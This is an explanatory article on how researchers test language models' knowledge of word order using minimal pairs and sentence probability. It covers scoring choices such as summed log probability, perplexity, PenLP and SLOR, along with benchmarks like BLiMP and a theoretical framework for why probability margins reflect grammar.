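# Testing language models on word order with minimal pairs and perplexity

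## What does a word-order test ask of a language model?

With a word-order test, researchers examine what a language model, the kind of program that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned about the order of words in a sentence. They take a sentence, make a second version with the same words in another order, and compute how probable the model makes each of the two. If the order that speakers of the language would expect comes out as the more probable one, the item counts as a success. Linguists care about the result because it bears on an old dispute over how much grammar a learner can pick up from examples alone. What models in particular have learned about grammar is still hotly debated, as Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) note in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*

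### What the model computes

A language model assigns a probability to every string of words. Most current models compute that probability from left to right, one token at a time. Tokens are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each point, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. After *The keys to the*, a reasonable model of English gives *door* a substantial probability and *of* almost none. Training adjusts the model on an enormous body of text so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Nobody labels the sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Researchers call a model with only this training a base model.

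The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products quickly become tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. Suppose a string has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second, given the first, a probability of 1/8. The string then has a probability of 1/16, and its log probability in base 2 is (−1) + (−3) = −4.

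Surprisal is the log probability with its sign reversed, so it is 1 for the first token and 3 for the second, which the model found less predictable. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) notes that psycholinguists also use surprisal, because it predicts how hard people find a text to process. Perplexity turns the surprisals into an average per token. In the example it is 4, because two tokens with a probability of one quarter each would have given the same total. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means more predictable text. If two strings have the same number of tokens, the one with the lower perplexity always has the higher log probability, but this may not hold for strings of different lengths.

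These tests require a model's token probabilities. Researchers can compute them when a model's weights are public, but many commercial services return only text or a small part of the probabilities. Most of the evidence on word order therefore comes from openly released models.

### From speakers' judgments to pairs of sentences

Linguists have long studied grammar by asking native speakers whether a sentence sounds acceptable, often alongside a nearly identical sentence. English speakers accept *The cats annoy Tim* and reject *The cats annoys Tim*. The two sentences differ only in the verb's ending, so the ending must be what makes the second one unacceptable. Two sentences form a minimal pair when they differ in only one respect and one should be more acceptable than the other.

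One could also ask a model directly, "Is this sentence grammatical?" Hu and colleagues argue that this underestimates what models know, because answering requires knowing what "grammatical" means and how to answer questions, as well as some grasp of grammar. They imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". Such a model could have learned exactly the same grammatical structure as other models and would still fail.

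The probability a language model assigns to a single sentence is hard to interpret. A grammatical sentence may be improbable because it is long, contains a rare name or describes an unlikely event. Minimal pairs control for these factors because both versions have nearly the same content and length. The difference in their log probabilities, called the margin, should therefore come mostly from the contrast under test. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the expected version has the higher probability, and guessing would give 50%. Researchers often say that a model "prefers" a sentence, meaning only that the model assigns it a higher probability.

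Definitions of the minimal pair vary slightly, which matters for word order. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models on many tasks, requires the two strings to differ in a single token. A reordered phrase does not fit that definition, since moving one word changes at least two positions. However, a reordered pair controls vocabulary more tightly than most pairs because both versions contain the same words, though it cannot control which words are adjacent.

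### Three kinds of constraint on word order

An order can be wrong in more than one sense, and what a success tells us depends on the sense.

Grammar fixes some word orders. For example, English permits *two fluffy dogs* but not *fluffy two dogs*. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) gives this example and tests how models order demonstratives, numerals and adjectives before a noun. A rule whose violation makes a phrase ill-formed in any context is a grammatical constraint. When a test item depends on such a rule, the researcher can decide the right answer in advance, and a model that gives the other order a higher probability gets the item wrong.

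Other word orders are preferred but not required. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024), a study of adjective order, gives the example of *large wooden box*, which most speakers would choose over *wooden large box*, although the second phrase breaks no rule and only sounds a little less natural. *Investigating Cross-Linguistic Adjective Ordering Tendencies with a Latent-Variable Model* (2020) makes the same observation about *a beautiful small black purse*. All of its reorderings are grammatical, but most native speakers would call only the original correct in most contexts. The usual order also has exceptions. *A Chinese brown bear* is as good as *a brown Chinese bear*, which follows the usual order, because *brown bear* names a kind of animal.

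For word-order preferences, the expected answer comes from what people tend to do. Jumelet and colleagues took two-adjective phrases from a corpus and treated the order found there as the expected one, while acknowledging that such preferences are graded. If a model occasionally favours the other order, its preference may only differ from one writer's choice on one occasion, which is not a grammatical error. The size of the margin between the two orders is also informative, but a count of wins omits it.

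The last case uses the same two adjectives. Someone pointing at a shelf may say *Take a WOODEN large box, not a plastic one*, with stress on the material. The order that sounded slightly off before is suitable here because the speaker is contrasting wood with plastic. Linguists treat this as a matter of information structure, the way a sentence separates what is already under discussion from what is new or contrasted. A pragmatic constraint is a condition that makes one well-formed order fit a given context better than another.

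When a minimal pair tests a pragmatic constraint, the correct order depends on the context. Without context, speakers still tend to prefer *large wooden box* to *wooden large box*, but this reflects only the general preference and doesn't show whether speakers or models adjust the order to the situation. To test that, the researcher has to present the same pair in at least two contexts that call for opposite orders. A model that always prefers the same order would then get half the items right.

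### How the tests developed

The first widely cited tests of this kind concerned verb forms. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and keep a running memory. They collected sentences from Wikipedia and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms where the verb was due. After *The keys to the cabinet*, the model should give *are* a higher probability than *is*, even though the nearest noun, *cabinet*, is singular.

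The language model tested by Linzen and colleagues chose the wrong verb form in 6.78% of all cases. Most cases were easy, with the subject right beside the verb. In the hardest sentences, where several nouns of the opposite number stood between the two, the model did worse than chance. A network trained directly to choose between singular and plural made only 0.83% errors overall, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to acquire agreement. Later scores count against that conclusion, but other researchers adopted the method.

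Comparing a model's probabilities for two forms of one word works only if the error is in that word and the earlier words are enough to detect it. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) compared the probabilities of complete sentences instead. They needed to do this for pairs such as *No students have ever lived here* and *Most students have ever lived here*, where the later word *ever* determines whether the first word is acceptable. Word-order tests also need whole-sentence probabilities, because a swap changes the context of every word that follows.

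Marvin and Linzen also generated their test sentences instead of relying on ones found in a corpus. They wrote templates with slots that a program filled from word lists, producing about 350,000 sentence pairs. The simplest template has slots for an article, a noun and a verb, and yields pairs such as *the author laughs* and *the author laugh*. People recruited online made the same forced choice as the models.

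They justified the extra work by arguing that average perplexity on ordinary text, the usual measure of a language model, obscures how well the model handles syntax. Most sentences are grammatically simple, so a model can achieve a good perplexity mainly by learning which words occur together and which topics are common. They cited a comparison in which the model with slightly better perplexity made three times as many errors on difficult cases of agreement as the other model.

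BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, turned these separate experiments into a standard. It appeared as a preprint in late 2019 and in a journal in 2020. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) searched syntax textbooks for well-established contrasts in English and wrote templates for 67 of them. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs for each contrast, which they call a paradigm, and grouped the paradigms into 12 phenomena, from agreement to the placement of question words. The vocabulary has over 3,000 entries, annotated to keep the program from combining words that do not fit together. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary entries and differ in at most one of them.

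Most of BLiMP tests the choice or form of a word, but some paradigms change only the word order. One pairs *Whose hat should Tonya wear?* with *Whose should Tonya wear hat?* GPT-2, the strongest model in the original study, gave the first order the higher probability in 82% of these pairs, while the LSTM did so in only 36%. Individual people chose the first order 99% of the time.

To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had twenty people judge each of five pairs from every paradigm. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judges did so 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5% on the whole benchmark and came within two points of the human score on subject–verb agreement, which had seemed too hard for language models in 2016. A 5-gram model, which relies only on how often sequences of up to five words occur in a corpus, scored 61.2%.

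Some of BLiMP's labels are open to dispute. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, reexamined the individual judgments and found 19 pairs out of 348 in which at most half of the judges had chosen the sentence that BLiMP treats as correct. This makes a perfect score a doubtful target, although it does not prove those labels wrong, since dialects differ and acceptability comes in degrees.

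Scores have changed surprisingly little since GPT-2. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) ran seven base models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families on the original pairs and obtained accuracies between 78.4% and 81.9%, about the same as GPT-2's. These models are far more capable than GPT-2 at almost everything else, so their grammar has probably improved too, and the comparison of sentence probabilities probably measures more than grammar. White and Arase warn that the probability of a sentence also reflects how natural it sounds, how long it is and which words it contains.

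Researchers still use minimal pairs despite these problems. Tang and Qu report that the method has been applied to more than a hundred languages. Two more papers appeared in November 2026: *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which presents a set of pairs for Romanian, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which calls minimal pairs a standard instrument.

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest recent addition on a single difficult phenomenon. It has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages and tests polarity items, words such as *ever* and *anymore* that need a negation or a similar environment. The team used no templates and took almost all its material from real sentences with annotated grammatical structure, which a program then altered, for instance by deleting the negation. In some English pairs the alteration changes the word order: *Have you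 sent this to congress yet?* becomes *You have sent this to congress yet*. The second order is normally good English and fails here only because *yet* has lost the question that allowed it, so BLiMPPI is not strictly a test of word order.

Güven and colleagues scored the pairs by sentence perplexity. Twelve multilingual models averaged 92.0% accuracy across the languages, and the best of them, Gemma-3-27B, reached 97.9%, against 63.2% for 5-gram models. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on pairs the 5-gram model got right and 87.7% on pairs it got wrong. They therefore use more than counts of short word sequences, but they do better where those counts already favor the right answer.

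A model that gives *two fluffy dogs* a higher probability than *fluffy two dogs* may have learned a rule about numerals and adjectives, or *two fluffy* may have appeared many times in its training data and *fluffy two* hardly ever. The same ambiguity applies to every reordered pair, so a higher probability for the expected order does not by itself show that the model has learned a rule.

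## How is a pair of word orders scored?

A researcher might compare the sentence *She saw two fluffy dogs.* with its reordering *She saw fluffy two dogs.* To score the pair, the researcher first runs both versions through the model's tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens. Here each version becomes six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The researcher then feeds each version to the model and records the log probability of every token given the tokens before it. The table shows example output, with invented numbers and natural logarithms.

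| Position | Expected order | Log probability | Other order | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She | −3.0 | She | −3.0 |
| 2 | saw | −4.0 | saw | −4.0 |
| 3 | two | −6.0 | fluffy | −9.0 |
| 4 | fluffy | −8.0 | two | −10.0 |
| 5 | dogs | −1.5 | dogs | −3.5 |
| 6 | . | −1.5 | . | −2.0 |
| Total | | −24.0 | | −31.5 |

Each total is the log probability of a whole sentence *s* with *T* tokens:

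log P(s) = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(t_T | t₁ … t_T₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". The margin for this pair is

margin = log P(expected order) − log P(other order) = −24.0 − (−31.5) = 7.5

Since *e* to the power 7.5 is about 1,800, this model makes the expected order about 1,800 times as probable as the other. A positive margin counts as a win, and pair accuracy is the fraction of pairs that are wins.

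The first two tokens don't affect the margin because they and their contexts are the same in both versions. Every token from the swap onwards can affect it, including *dogs* and the full stop, which did not move. No single position would work as a score. For example, comparing *two* with *fluffy* at position 3 mostly reflects which word is more likely after *She saw*.

A model can't score the first word unless something precedes it, which matters whenever the reordering changes that word. In *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) put a special start marker before the text to provide this context and left the marker itself out of the total.

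### Orders with different numbers of tokens

Now suppose that order A has 6 tokens and a total log probability of −30, while order B has 8 tokens and a total of −36. Order A is the more probable string, since its log probability is higher by 6. Many studies, however, divide each total by the number of tokens before comparing, which gives a mean log probability of −5 for A and −4.5 for B. Perplexity, which is exp(−log P(s) ÷ T), is about 148 for A and 90 for B, so B now scores better.

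B has the same total log probability as A plus two more tokens at −3 each. Any extra token makes a string less probable, but a token whose log probability is above the string's average also lowers the perplexity. The two measures cannot disagree when the token counts are equal, because dividing both totals by the same number does not change which is larger. They disagree when the longer string has the lower total log probability but the ratio of the totals, longer to shorter, is smaller than the ratio of the token counts. Here the ratios are 36/30, or 1.2, and 8/6, or about 1.33.

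Published tests differ on this choice. *SLING* (Song, Krishna and colleagues), a set of 38,000 Mandarin Chinese pairs, counts an item as correct when the acceptable sentence has the lower perplexity. *CxMP* (2026), a benchmark for the meaning of grammatical constructions, uses the mean log probability to reduce the effect of length. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) describes lower perplexity and higher likelihood as equivalent, which is true only when both sentences have the same number of tokens.

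Two other scores are meant to correct for length more carefully. PenLP, which comes from machine translation, divides the total by ((5 + T) ÷ 6) to the power 0.8. This divisor grows more slowly than the token count, so PenLP compensates for sentence length, but less than the mean does. SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, also corrects for word frequency. It takes the total, subtracts the log probability that the same tokens would have if each occurred independently at its usual rate, and divides the result by the number of tokens. In the next table, L is the total log probability and U is this frequency baseline, with invented values of −54 for A and −62 for B.

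| Score | Formula | Order A | Order B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log probability | L | −30 | −36 | A |
| Mean log probability | L ÷ T | −5.0 | −4.5 | B |
| Perplexity (lower wins) | exp(−L ÷ T) | 148 | 90 | B |
| PenLP | L ÷ ((5 + T) ÷ 6)^0.8 | −18.5 | −19.4 | A |
| SLOR | (L − U) ÷ T | 4.0 | 3.25 | A |

SLOR is mainly useful for comparing sentences with different words. If both orders contain exactly the same tokens, U and T are the same for both, so SLOR ranks them the same way as the sum. SLOR also requires token frequencies from the model's training data. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) left SLOR out of *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* because the developers of the models they used had not published that data. Frequencies from another corpus can be used instead, though they may not match those in the training data.

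Ide and colleagues compared the sum, the mean and PenLP on BLiMP and on CLiMP, a similar Chinese benchmark, using models from 2024. For every model on both benchmarks, the sum was the most accurate, followed by PenLP and then the mean. The sum led the mean by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points on BLiMP and by 8.7 to 11.1 points on CLiMP. The gap on CLiMP is larger than many of the differences between models that such benchmarks are supposed to reveal.

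The sum's higher accuracy does not make it the fairer score, because it would gain wins from length alone if the acceptable sentences in a benchmark had fewer tokens. Ide and colleagues tested whether success depended on the difference in token count, using sentences placed in a fixed frame about grammaticality. With the sum, success became less likely as the acceptable sentence grew longer relative to its partner, with a correlation of −0.118 on BLiMP and −0.135 on CLiMP. With PenLP, the correlations were positive, at 0.094 and 0.182, so PenLP overcorrected. Its exponent of 0.8 came from earlier work and was not fitted to these pairs, so a weaker correction might bring the correlations closer to zero.

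They also tried two ways of avoiding the length problem altogether. The first put both sentences in one frame, so that the whole string had the same material and length whichever sentence came first, but accuracy on BLiMP fell to between 58.5% and 72.1%. The second asked about each sentence separately and compared the probabilities of the answer "Yes", which is equally long in both cases. This nearly eliminated the correlation with length (−0.019 and 0.051), but it measures how the model answers a question, not how probable the sentence is.

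Length correction may matter less for some purposes, such as predicting which of two sentences people would choose. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) made these predictions from sentence probabilities. Adding the mean and PenLP to the plain log probability improved the predictions by only 0.95% on average and did not change the ranking of the models.

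None of these corrections is neutral for pairs of unequal length. If many pairs have a different winner under the sum than under the mean, the result depends on the choice of score, and a study should report both scores.

### What reordering does to the tokens

Pimentel and Meister (2024) explain in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that most tokenisers split a text into words before cutting the words into smaller pieces. A word in the middle of a sentence therefore usually becomes the same tokens wherever it stands. Swapping *large* and *wooden* before *box* doesn't change the token count, so all the scores in the table above rank the two orders the same way. But written Chinese has no spaces between words, so reordering can put different characters next to each other and change how the tokeniser groups them.

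The start of a sentence causes trouble in English too. In many models the space before a word is part of its first token, so *yesterday* with a space in front and *yesterday* without one are different tokens. The first word of a text normally has no space in front and is capitalized. *Yesterday she left* and *She left yesterday* therefore contain the same three words, but the tokens for *yesterday* and *she* differ between them. A rare word may also split into a different number of tokens. A fixed opening such as *I heard that* avoids the problem because the reordered words no longer come first.

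Some reorderings change a neighbouring word, as when *a small old house* becomes *an old small house*. The article *an* is rarer than *a*, and it makes the next word easier to predict because it rules out most words that begin with a consonant sound. The margin therefore partly reflects a preference between the articles. Researchers can avoid this by using *the* or by choosing adjectives that take the same article.

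*Gave a book to her* has one more word than *gave her a book*. Summing the log probabilities of the words lowers the longer version's score by the full amount for *to*. Averaging them may favor the longer version, because *to* is easy to predict after *gave a book*. No choice of vocabulary removes this difference, but a researcher can compare the margin between the two versions across two sets of sentences, for example with a short recipient (*her*) and a long one (*the woman who lived next door*). The effect of *to* is roughly the same in both sets, so most of it cancels when one margin is subtracted from the other. The comparison shows whether the model's preference shifts with the length of the recipient, even if its overall preference for one construction is hard to interpret.

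### Scoring the sentence or only the phrase

A researcher can also score only the phrase whose order changes. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of three parts: the words before the phrase, the phrase given those words, and the rest given everything before it. The opening words are the same in both orders, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. In the *fluffy dogs* example, the phrase given its context scores −15.5 in the expected order and −22.5 in the other, a margin of 7.0. The full stop contributes the remaining 0.5 of the full-sentence margin.

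In a long sentence, the words after the phrase can contribute much more to the score. If an odd order makes these words harder to predict, that may be part of the evidence, and only the whole-sentence score includes it. The later words can also add differences unrelated to the constraint. Scoring only the phrase in its context leaves out those unrelated differences, but it misses any violation that shows up only later. A phrase scored by itself has no context, and its first word has the same tokenisation problems as the first word of a sentence.

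Phrase scores also have a subtler problem with spaces. In Pimentel and Meister's example, the context is *She saw the* and the next word is *mark*. The probability of the token *mark* includes the probability of *marker* and other longer words that begin with the same token, so it is too high for the word *mark* alone. It doesn't account for whether the word ends there.

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, show where the missing part goes. In *I was a mat in France*, the model has good reason to expect *mat* to continue as *matron*. It therefore gives *in* a low probability, and some of the oddness of *mat* turns up in the score of the following word. Both papers arrived at the same correction:

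p(word | context) = p(its tokens | context) × b(after the word) ÷ b(before the word)

Here *b* is the probability that the next token starts a new word or ends the text.

In a phrase of several words, the factor after one word is the same as the factor before the next, so most of these factors cancel and only those at the two edges of the phrase remain. Both orders follow the same opening, so the factor at the left edge cancels in the margin. The correction can therefore change the margin only if the model assigns a different probability to a word boundary at the end of the phrase in each order. That difference is probably small for two adjectives before the same noun, but it may be larger when the reordering puts a different word last. Oh and Schuler expect the largest effects at the ends of phrases and clauses, where the model often predicts a punctuation mark instead of a space. Pimentel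 and Meister add that researchers must decide whether punctuation counts as the start of a new word, since the formula depends on it.

The correction hardly matters for whole sentences. Oh and Schuler point out that it changes the total only by the probability of the boundary after the final word. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses of word probabilities with the corrected formula, the values changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions stayed the same.

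### Masked models and closed models

Everything so far applies to models that read from left to right. Much of the earlier work used masked models such as BERT, which learn to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides. The probabilities from a masked model do not multiply into the probability of a sentence. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) uses a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. The researcher hides one token at a time, reads the log probability of the hidden token given all the others, and adds up the results:

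PLL(s) = log p(t₁ | all other tokens) + … + log p(t_T | all other tokens)

*Transparency at the Source* (2023) also derives a pseudo-perplexity from this sum by averaging over the tokens and taking the exponential, as with ordinary perplexity. The difference from a true probability is clearest in a fixed name such as *Hong Kong*. A left-to-right model has to predict *Hong* before *Kong* has appeared, and may give it a low probability. A masked model predicts each half of the name with the other half available, so it gives both tokens a probability close to 1. *Masked Language Model Scoring* presents this as an advantage, because the score then depends more on how fluent a sentence is than on how likely its content is.

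The same effect distorts the scores of words that consist of several tokens. BERT's tokeniser splits *souvenir* into *so*, *uven* and *ir*, and each piece is easy to guess from the other two, however surprising the word is in the sentence. Kauf and Ivanova therefore hid the target piece and all later pieces of the same word. On BLiMP this raised the accuracy of four masked models by between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points. Hiding the whole word gave lower accuracy than their method for all four. Both versions contain the same long words in a pure reordering, so much of the distortion should cancel, but not all of it, because each piece also depends on its neighbours.

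Both versions of the score remain in use. Arps and colleagues adopted Kauf and Ivanova's correction, while *CxMP* cites the original method. *CxMP* also tests GPT-5, whose token probabilities outsiders cannot read, so the researchers showed it both sentences, labeled A and B, in random order, and told it to choose the more likely one. This gives a pair accuracy but no margin, and the model's choice may not match its internal probabilities.

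### Why accuracy and margin can disagree

Pair accuracy ignores the size of each margin. In an invented example, one model has margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and −6.0 on four pairs, and another has 5.0, 6.0, −0.1 and −0.2 on the same pairs. The first model has an accuracy of 75% and an average margin of −1.35, while the second has an accuracy of 50% and an average margin of about 2.7. Three of the first model's margins are so close to zero that a small change of wording could reverse those results. However, a single extreme pair can dominate the average, as the −6.0 does here. A plot of all the margins, or at least their median, makes both problems visible.

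Some evidence suggests that the size of the margin is meaningful. Hu and colleagues predicted that in well-matched pairs, larger margins would go with larger differences in how acceptable people rate the two sentences, and they found this correlation in English and Chinese data. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, proposes the difference in surprisal as a possible measure of a model's confidence, but calls the strength of that relationship an open question. Margins are harder to compare across models because some models generally give more extreme probabilities.

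When both orders have the same number of tokens, summed and per-token scores pick the same winner but give different margins. In the *fluffy dogs* example, dividing the margin of 7.5 by six tokens gives 1.25 per token. If the same phrase were in a 30-token sentence and the total margin stayed at 7.5, the margin per token would be only 0.25. Comparing average perplexities would then make the model look less sensitive to the order in long sentences, even though it handled the phrase the same way. For such pairs, the summed margin avoids this problem.

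### Items that share words or frames

A program can combine 20 pairs of adjectives with 50 sentence frames to produce 1,000 test items. These items are not independent, since a model that prefers *large wooden* in one frame will probably prefer it in the next. If accuracy is 80%, 1,000 independent items would give a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which measures how much the accuracy would vary from one sample of items to another. If the result depended only on the adjectives, there would be just 20 independent observations and the standard error would be about 9 points.

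In real test sets, results for items that share the same adjectives are usually partly correlated, so the items count as fewer independent ones. A common approximation divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items that share the same adjectives and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 50 items per adjective pair and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 items count as about 93 independent ones. Scoring the same sentences again does not increase this number, because a model with fixed weights computes essentially the same probabilities each time.

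The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test items, can take the shared material into account. Ide and colleagues drew 67,000 BLiMP pairs with replacement, 1,000 times, to test whether their new scoring methods beat the plain sum. They rightly compared the methods on the same items, but they drew the pairs one by one, which treats 1,000 sentences from a single template as independent. Their test therefore shows that the differences are reliable for BLiMP's own constructions but provides much weaker evidence about new ones. To generalise further, a researcher has to draw whole templates at a time, or all the items that share a pair of adjectives.

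The alternative is a mixed-effects regression, a statistical model that gives each group of related items its own baseline. Oh and Schuler used this method for reading times, with separate baselines for readers and test items. For word order, the corresponding model would be

margin = average margin + effect of the adjective pair + effect of the frame + remaining variation

The uncertainty of the average margin then reflects how few adjective pairs and frames the researcher tried. The same statistical model can include the difference in token count as another predictor, and a logistic version works for wins and losses.

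An overall accuracy above 80% can also hide much lower accuracy on some constructions. Ide and colleagues separated the BLiMP paradigms in which the two sentences of a pair contain the same words in a different order. Accuracy on these averaged 71.6% across models and methods, compared with 87.9% on the rest. The gap was smaller for people, who scored 83.1% and 89.7%.

All of these methods describe one trained model. A claim about a type of model also requires several training runs, because the random starting values affect what a model learns. Arps and colleagues trained three copies of each of their models, which build sentence structures while learning to predict text. They found that copies trained on identical data produced considerably different structures.

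## Why should a higher probability say anything about grammar?

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that a sentence can be grammatical without being at all probable. Nobody had any reason to say his example, *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, but English speakers recognise it as well formed. They don't recognise the same words in reverse order, *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*, as well formed. Chomsky also expected that anyone who ranked word sequences by their statistical resemblance to English would find "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list", a line that Hu and colleagues quote.

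Ungrammatical sentences can be fairly probable, too. People often write things like *The key to the cabinets are on the table*, because the plural *cabinets* comes right before the verb. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this error with a long, grammatical sentence about a key so rusty that it no longer fits the keyhole. The ungrammatical sentence is almost certainly more likely to appear in real text, so a model that gives it the higher probability has predicted text correctly, which is all that its training rewards.

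It isn't obvious why a model's assigning a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair should count as evidence about grammar. For years researchers gave only the informal answer that the two sentences differ only in grammar. Hu and colleagues turned this answer into a derivation with explicit assumptions, which makes it possible to see when it fails.

### Messages and errors

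In their framework, a writer starts with a message and puts it into words. The result usually follows the grammar, but now and then the writer makes an error. The probability of a string is the sum over every way in which it could have come about:

P(string) = sum over all messages m of P(m) × [P(no error | m) × P(string | m, no error) + P(error | m) × P(string | m, error)]

The framework gives each message exactly one grammatical wording to keep the mathematics simple. Each grammatical string is then the error-free wording of one message, and an ungrammatical string can only come from an error. Errors have a small probability, ε, which is roughly the same for all messages, and they usually leave the string close to what the writer intended.

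Almost all the probability of a grammatical string comes from its own message, worded without error. This gives the first approximation in Hu and colleagues' derivation:

log P(good) ≈ log P(m)

The ungrammatical version mostly appears when a writer intends the same message and slips once:

log P(bad) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

The term A covers two further influences. One is K, the number of different errors that the writer could have made, since any particular error accounts for only part of ε. The other is the probability of any other messages whose correct wording is also one error away from the bad string. If there are none, A is simply 1/K. Hu and colleagues treat A as constant across well-matched pairs. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

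margin ≈ −log ε − log A

and the message has dropped out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that writers get the word order wrong in one sentence out of a hundred, and that each sentence has 50 equally likely wrong orders. Any particular wrong order is then 5,000 times less probable than the right one. The table applies this ratio to a common message, with a probability of one in a million, and a rare one, with a probability of one in a trillion.

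| Sentence | Log probability (natural) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| She saw two fluffy dogs | −13.8 | |
| She saw fluffy two dogs | −22.3 | 8.5 |
| She saw two striped okapis | −27.6 | |
| She saw striped two okapis | −36.1 | 8.5 |

The margin is 8.5 in both pairs, although one message is a million times as probable as the other. But the ungrammatical sentence about dogs is more probable than the grammatical one about okapis. Comparing the two orders of one sentence isolates how much the error lowers the probability, whereas comparing sentences from different pairs mostly measures how often people write about each animal.

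The derivation describes how people produce text. To apply it to language models, we assume that a model trained on enough text has learned these probabilities reasonably accurately. The derivation does not specify how the model arrives at them.

### When the message does not cancel

Hu and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to match messages with the eight strings formed by combining *The* or *A*, *moon* or *moons*, and *emerge* or *emerges*. Three of them are grammatical: *The moon emerges*, *A moon emerges* and *The moons emerge*. Because Earth has one moon, people write about one moon more often than about several, and GPT-2's probabilities reflect this. It gave *The moons emerge* a lower probability than the ungrammatical *The moon emerge*.

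Hu and colleagues count these two strings, which differ by one letter, among the seven minimal pairs in their example. But *The moon emerge* is also one letter away from *The moon emerges*, and most readers would assume the writer meant that sentence. Hu and colleagues' definition requires that the bad string is very likely a failed attempt at the good string's message, so strictly speaking this pair does not qualify. If the message about one moon were 10,000 times as probable as the message about several, A in the formula would be so large that, with the error rates from the table, the ungrammatical string would be about twice as probable as the grammatical one.

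Pairs that change a name or a pronoun can mislead in a similar way. *Cordelia went to the store herself* is grammatical and *He went to the store herself* is not, but few people are called Cordelia and many sentences begin with *He*. A model that gives the second string a higher probability may still have learned the rule for *herself*.

Reordered pairs avoid this problem, but moving a word can change the meaning. Someone testing whether a model has learned that English adjectives precede nouns can't use *She painted the red door* and *She painted the door red*, because the second is also good English and means that the painting made the door red. The researcher therefore has to check what else the supposedly wrong order could mean, as well as count the differences between the two strings.

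### Three predictions and how they fared

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B for English, and a version of GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for Chinese.

If the message largely determines the probability of both sentences in a pair, then pairs with a more probable grammatical sentence should also have a more probable ungrammatical one. The log probabilities were strongly correlated in all the datasets, including one of deliberately implausible sentences like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." This prediction was easy to satisfy because the two sentences in a pair share most of their words, so even word frequencies alone would produce some correlation. But the result does rule out the idea that a model gives all ungrammatical strings about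 the same tiny probability.

The correlation should also weaken when the two sentences differ more in meaning. They measured this difference with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by the distance between the embeddings, and the correlation generally fell as the distance grew.

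The second prediction was that larger margins go with larger differences in people's ratings. As noted earlier, this held in both languages. The framework predicts it because, if the message cancels, both differences should reflect how serious the error is. Hu and colleagues took 1,883 English pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. In earlier studies, native speakers had rated each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. In some of the published pairs, the two sentences had little in common. For example, a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck was paired with *The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence*. Hu and colleagues therefore dropped the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in wording before they computed the correlation.

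This relationship should also weaken as the meanings diverge (the paper's prediction 2b). It did in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear sign of it. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in similarity, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the Chinese embeddings were of lower quality. The sample was also small, with at most 213 pairs split into ten groups of about 20, too few for a stable correlation. The Chinese result therefore doesn't support the prediction, but it is only weak evidence against it.

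According to the third prediction, probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once nobody pairs them up. In the framework, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence g beats a randomly chosen ungrammatical sentence u only if

log P(message of g) − log P(message of u) > log ε − log K

With the invented error rates above, the right-hand side is −8.5. The grammatical sentence gets the lower probability whenever its message is more than 5,000 times less probable than the other sentence's message, and the probabilities of two messages easily differ by that much.

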